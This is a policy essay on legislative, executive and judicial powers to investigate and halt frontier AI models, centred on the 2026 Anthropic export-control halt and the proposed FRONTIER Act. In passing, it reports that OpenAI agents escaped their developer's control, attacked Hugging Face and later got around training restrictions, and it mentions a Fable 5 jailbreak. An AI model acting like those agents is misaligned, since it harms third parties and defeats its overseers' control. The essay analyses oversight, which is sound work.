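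A parliamentary committee on AI was already at work. It had 12 members from the governing party, the opposition and the independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. On October 6 it questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Kwon apologized and said staff had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, and said it had recently told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

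Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. This gave legislators clear evidence that voluntary reporting was too weak. Kwon told them OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, which the government was considering.

The committee could not fine OpenAI, inspect its systems or make it keep Kwon's promises. It also had to accept Kwon in place of Sam Altman, who declined to appear. Australia's parliament can jail people for contempt for up to six months, and in 1955 it imprisoned two newspapermen for three months. But a summons has little practical force against someone in California, and parliament can fine a company only up to 25,000 Australian dollars.

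A legislature can reach a foreign executive more easily when he visits its country. In November 2018, a British parliamentary committee wanted internal Facebook documents, and Mark Zuckerberg had refused to testify. The committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American businessman who had obtained the documents through a lawsuit, was visiting London. A parliamentary official went to his hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents after a warning that he could be imprisoned. The committee published about 250 pages.

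On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He sent Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by October 1. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he wanted records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. He also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from what it had published.

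Hawley accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew that its agents were misbehaving. He relied on an outside assessment by two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the researchers had not determined when OpenAI found out. Only OpenAI's internal records could show when it knew.

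| Legislator | Request | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian joint committee | Testimony about breaches of government websites | An apology, an admission and promises from Kwon |
| Senator Hawley | Answers to 16 questions and internal records by October 1 | A statement referring to OpenAI's published report |
| Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about OpenAI's models | The same statement |
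| Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat | Incident logs by August 24 | Some of the logs, on August 31 |

*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (Business Standard, 2026) reports the statement to the two senators. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes Casar's experience and appeared in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. All three Americans began with requests that carried no penalty for refusal, and none could order OpenAI to stop a test, improve its monitoring or compensate Hugging Face.

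These legislators' power to demand information also depends on which party controls their chamber. Hawley opened his investigation as the chair of a subcommittee in a Republican-led Senate, while Casar wrote to OpenAI as a member of the House minority. When control of a chamber changes, a new chair can drop an old investigation, and members who could only ask for records may gain the power to demand them. An election can therefore revive or end an inquiry for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

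These inquiries could still lead to legislation. Casar is sponsoring the House version of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules. But Congress has a poor record of turning concern about technology into law. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended AI safeguards and at least $32 billion of spending, and Business Standard reports that Congress did little to follow up. A legislature's power to amend a failing law is less useful if its members rarely agree on amendments.

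### What legislators have time to check

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of supervising an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding regular hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, and they then respond to the complaints.

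The two political scientists argued that legislators sensibly prefer the second method, responding to complaints. A member who spends a month examining an agency and finds nothing wrong has helped no voter. If she responds to a complaint, she works on a problem that someone cares about and can take credit for solving it. Congress may therefore be supervising quite well even when it appears inactive.

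Routinely checking frontier AI developers' safety promises would take a legislature a great deal of time. If six developers each released ten models a year, and each developer's safety framework contained 20 promises about every model, spending one hour on each promise would take 1,200 hours a year. A committee that held 40 three-hour hearings a year would have 120 hours of hearings for all its subjects.

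Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on complaints, takes less effort than looking for violations themselves, but it works only if somebody notices the problem. Hugging Face could see that intruders had entered its systems, so it could complain. Australian officials didn't notice the Medicare breach, and nobody outside a laboratory would notice if it skipped a biological weapons test. Legislators who wait for complaints will hear mostly about harms that have already happened.

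Research on Congress gives some reason for optimism. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that this oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is badly organized for it. But both studied public agencies, which depend on Congress for their money and legal powers much more than AI developers do.

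Legislators could pass laws that give them better warning of AI risks. Many of the warnings that AI laws now require go to executive agencies in confidence, and California's legislature will see only an anonymized yearly summary of serious incidents. Congress could give a committee the right to be "fully and currently informed", which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had and which Congress gave its intelligence committees in the 1970s. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *Chadha*, but not the right to information.

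The members would then need staff who could understand what they received. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it closed the office to save about $22 million a year. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

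## Who can order a model halted, and how fast

Passing a law takes months, and even a legislative committee with good technical advisers can't switch off a dangerous model. Somebody else has to do that within hours or days, usually before the evidence is complete. People may die if the order comes too late, but if a safe model is halted, hospitals, programmers and security teams lose a tool they rely on, and its developer loses income.

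Anthropic was taking in $47 billion a year in May 2026. If one model earned half the revenue of a company that size, halting it for 45 days would cost the company about $2.9 billion. If the halt would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it would be worth that cost once the chance of the disaster occurring in those 45 days exceeded about 0.3%. But if the worst outcome were $1 billion of property damage, roughly the threshold for a catastrophic loss in American frontier AI laws, the halt would cost more than the disaster. Officials therefore need narrower options than switching a model off for everyone.

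### The halt of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and rejected mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

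The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report that Amazon's chief executive had apparently warned the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Amodei refused. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which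 other public models could find too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and agreed to give the government access to models before release (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). His wording describes a licensing process, which the President had rejected four weeks earlier.

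The halt got a weakness fixed, but outsiders still can't tell whether the weakness justified 18 days without the models. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt security teams who were using the models for defense. The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the release of technology, while a person who types a question into a chatbot never receives the model itself. A legal software company sued on similar grounds on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little time to rule.

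### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that meets the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's SB 53. The risk must come from the model helping with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

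The Secretary would have to put the facts and reasons in writing and describe any fix that would remove the danger. He could halt the whole model or only some uses, for example by blocking cybersecurity tasks but allowing medical research. The order could cover training and internal use as well as public release. Unless it provided otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained largely on the halted one, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by building a close copy.

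In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. The table shows the longest timetable the bill allows before a first renewal.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
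| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | If the developer sues on day 45, a federal court in Washington must have set a schedule |
| 135 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

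For the first 45 days, the executive branch holds nearly all the power. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information he relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but he or a hearing officer he picks decides whether he has proved it.

Judges can't review a provisional order unless the developer claims that it violates the Constitution. Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge to a final order, and its ruling can be appealed to the court above it. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. She can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because she would have weighed the evidence differently. Congress receives every order and a report twice a year, but it has no vote. After *Chadha*, it could cancel an order only by passing a law.

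The fine for disobeying a halt order, up to $10 million per violation per day, could be less than a large company would earn by leaving the model on. A company with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in about $129 million a day. If the halted model brought in half of that, a day's revenue from it would be more than six times the maximum daily fine for one violation. Prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations are a stronger deterrent. So are court orders, which a judge must grant once the federal attorney general shows that someone has disobeyed or is about to. State attorneys general have no role in enforcing halt orders, so the Justice Department could let a company ignore one.

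Had the bill been in force during the June halt, Lutnick would have had to state that Fable 5 threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, and to tell Congress why by June 15. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, he would have struggled to make that statement. But even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, he would have had 30 days to decide, and the halt lasted only 18. The models could therefore have been shut off and restored without anyone outside his department judging the evidence.

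The bill makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent another halt like June's only if the government cited that risk as its reason. The June letter relied on national security and export rules about military intelligence. A president could describe a danger as serious but not catastrophic, use export controls again, and face fewer checks on the halt despite having a weaker reason for it.

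The White House might not need an order to halt a model. In late June, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers, and OpenAI agreed, as Lau and colleagues report. An informal request has no expiry date, and a judge has nothing to review unless the company is willing to sue.

The July text of the bill is still in the House committee. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The Senate Commerce Committee postponed its own AI bills until September because its members couldn't agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The version that Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, Lau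 and colleagues write, citing Politico. A competing bipartisan bill would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). That would take the decision away from a department that also promotes American exports, but the President can dismiss the Homeland Security Secretary just as easily.

### European recalls and court injunctions

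The European Commission would need longer to get a model restricted or recalled. It can request this only where "necessary and appropriate", so it would probably want to test the model first. It had announced no evaluation by early December 2026, so a recall would realistically take months. Interim measures could be quicker, but the Commission has not yet used them against a general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover a model that a developer runs only inside its own laboratory, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

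Italy's data protection authority has acted against AI companies within days. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and ordered a block two days later. It is independent of Italy's ministers, so a regulator doesn't need to be under political control to act this quickly. But it was applying a familiar privacy law in one country, and judging whether a model could help cause a mass-casualty attack would take longer.

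A court can also act quickly if someone asks it to. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order the same day, without hearing the other side, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer, the plaintiff must show that she will probably win and will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the defendant and the public interest.

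California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has an easier task in state court. If he shows that he will probably win under a law that expressly allows injunctions, judges presume that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The Unfair Competition Law, which he is using against OpenAI, expressly allows injunctions.

A private party seeking an injunction has to show that it faces harm itself, and it must usually post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves wrong. Few could cover the losses from halting a leading model. Urgent private cases can also be slow. In November 2024 Elon Musk asked a federal judge to block OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and she refused 95 days later.

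Judges may also hesitate because developers argue that a model's output is protected speech. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge issued a temporary order within a day and a preliminary injunction 17 days after that. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information. A court order against one AI developer would likewise do little if a rival had already released a model with the same abilities.

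| Route | What the official or applicant needs | Covers internal use? | Realistic time to a first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as in June 2026 | A national security concern, with no public standard | Only by foreign staff | Hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Hours or days |
| EU recall request | Evidence that it is necessary, probably from a test of the model | Doubtful | Months |
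| Injunction for an attorney general | A probable breach of the law and a threat to the public | Yes | Days if temporary, weeks or months if longer |
| Injunction for a private party | A probable breach, irreparable harm to itself and usually a bond | Only if it threatens that party | Days if temporary, weeks or months if longer |

### Who could have acted on the Hugging Face attack

Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from OpenAI's agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

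The agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and began to contain them. By July 23 the escape was public, and Representative Erin Houchin cited it when she and her colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

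On August 18 OpenAI said that it had paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 20 another of its agents got around restrictions during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. No authority had publicly ordered any of these pauses.

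The table gives the latest date by which each institution must have known about the agents' role. Officials may have heard privately before then.

| Institution | Knew by | Earliest it could have acted | First known formal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May, in part; July 20 for the attack | May | Began containing the agents on July 20 |
| Hugging Face | July 23; it knew of the attack by July 16 | About July 23, by suing OpenAI | Disclosed the attack on July 16 |
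| Commerce Department | July 23 | July 23, through export controls | No halt announced |
| Congress | July 23 | July 23, but only by asking questions | Requests for records in August |
| California attorney general | July 23 | Within days, by asking a judge for a temporary order | Subpoena in early October; lawsuit on November 16 |
| European Commission | July 31 | August 2, when its powers began | Information requests in late August |

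No outside institution could have stopped the attack, which ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Only people inside the company had a chance to stop it, and they missed the warning in May. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report a loss of control within 72 hours would probably not have helped, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had lost control. An emergency power works only if someone with inside access can recognize an early sign and pass it on. The bill would give part of that job to private verifiers.

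A halt could still have prevented later escapes, but the available tools were poorly suited to ordering one. An export order like the one in June would have barred foreign nationals but let OpenAI's American staff continue the tests that had gone wrong. Bonta could have asked a judge to suspend those tests within days. He sued 116 days after the incident became public, mostly because of the time taken by the investigation, not the court.

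Even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the Commerce Secretary would have faced a hard decision on July 23. The agents had escaped their developer's control, which the bill covers, but the attack had injured nobody. He would have had to argue that the same agents might soon cause $1 billion of damage or more than 50 casualties, after OpenAI had begun to contain them. If he had halted only the risky tests, he could have acted on weaker evidence with little disruption to the public, since customers could have kept using the company's released models.

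### Punishing one company and sparing another

An official who can halt a model within hours can also use that power to punish a company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans in June to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This looks like unequal treatment, but it doesn't prove a political motive. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and the White House asked for limits on OpenAI's models later that month.

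An official who spared a favored company would be harder for outsiders to notice, because nothing visible would happen. The President can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, and presidents do intervene for particular firms. In November 2026, Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Lau and colleagues. A Commerce Secretary who knew that the President favored a developer might decide that a risk wasn't imminent.

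The bill's expiry dates guard against an order lasting longer than the danger. The Secretary can't keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts, but he can renew a final order any number of times if he makes a new finding each time. One provisional order, one final order and three renewals would keep a model offline for 405 days, by which time newer models would probably have replaced it. The Secretary can also use the expiry dates to help a favored company by letting a justified order lapse, though he would have to explain this to Congress within seven days.

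Written reasons make an arbitrary halt harder to defend in court. But the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. He could stop a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, let the order expire, and never explain the halt to the public. Publishing a redacted version of the provisional order within a week would close this gap.

The bill has no similar safeguard against inaction. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, the emergency provisions wouldn't require him to record his decision or explain it. His reports to Congress would list the orders he had issued but not those he had refused to issue. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any supervisor who can stop a model to record decisions not to act and have someone else review those decisions. They cite the Swiss regulator that worried about Credit Suisse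 for years without using its strongest powers, until the bank collapsed in 2023.

A record helps only if somebody outside sees it in time, and nobody outside saw the FAA's estimate of further 737 MAX crashes in time. Congress could require the Secretary to respond in writing to a verifier's warning within 72 hours and send the response to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. That wouldn't force him to act, but he would know that his opponents had his reasons before any disaster.

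### Who should be able to extend a halt

*Who Can Say No?* proposes taking part of the decision to halt away from both politicians and companies. A supervisory team would work inside each laboratory, paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contributed. The team could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a secure test environment. Only a separate independent body could extend an emergency stop beyond a short initial period, and the laboratory would have a fast appeal.

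This team might have noticed the unauthorized traffic in May and could have stopped the tests without waiting for a government. But the plan would begin with a contract, with legislation to follow, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract when a stop would cost the most. The independent body doesn't exist yet, and the team would still rely on the laboratory for access and expertise. Three of the proposal's four authors also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

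*Slaughter* would make it hard for Congress to let an agency independent of the President extend a halt. Congress could give that power to judges instead, as it has done with intelligence surveillance. In an emergency, the US attorney general can approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a judge has seen the evidence, but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. Under a similar rule for AI, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model immediately and would then have a week to apply to a court for an extension. Such a rule would have required him to take his evidence about Fable 5 to a judge by June 19.

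A judge might misunderstand the evidence and release a dangerous model, so she would need neutral technical advice, perhaps from a government testing laboratory. She also couldn't act unless the Secretary issued an order, so Congress could let state attorneys general and licensed verifiers ask the same court for a temporary halt. Some of their applications would be weak, but the Secretary could no longer protect a favored company by doing nothing.
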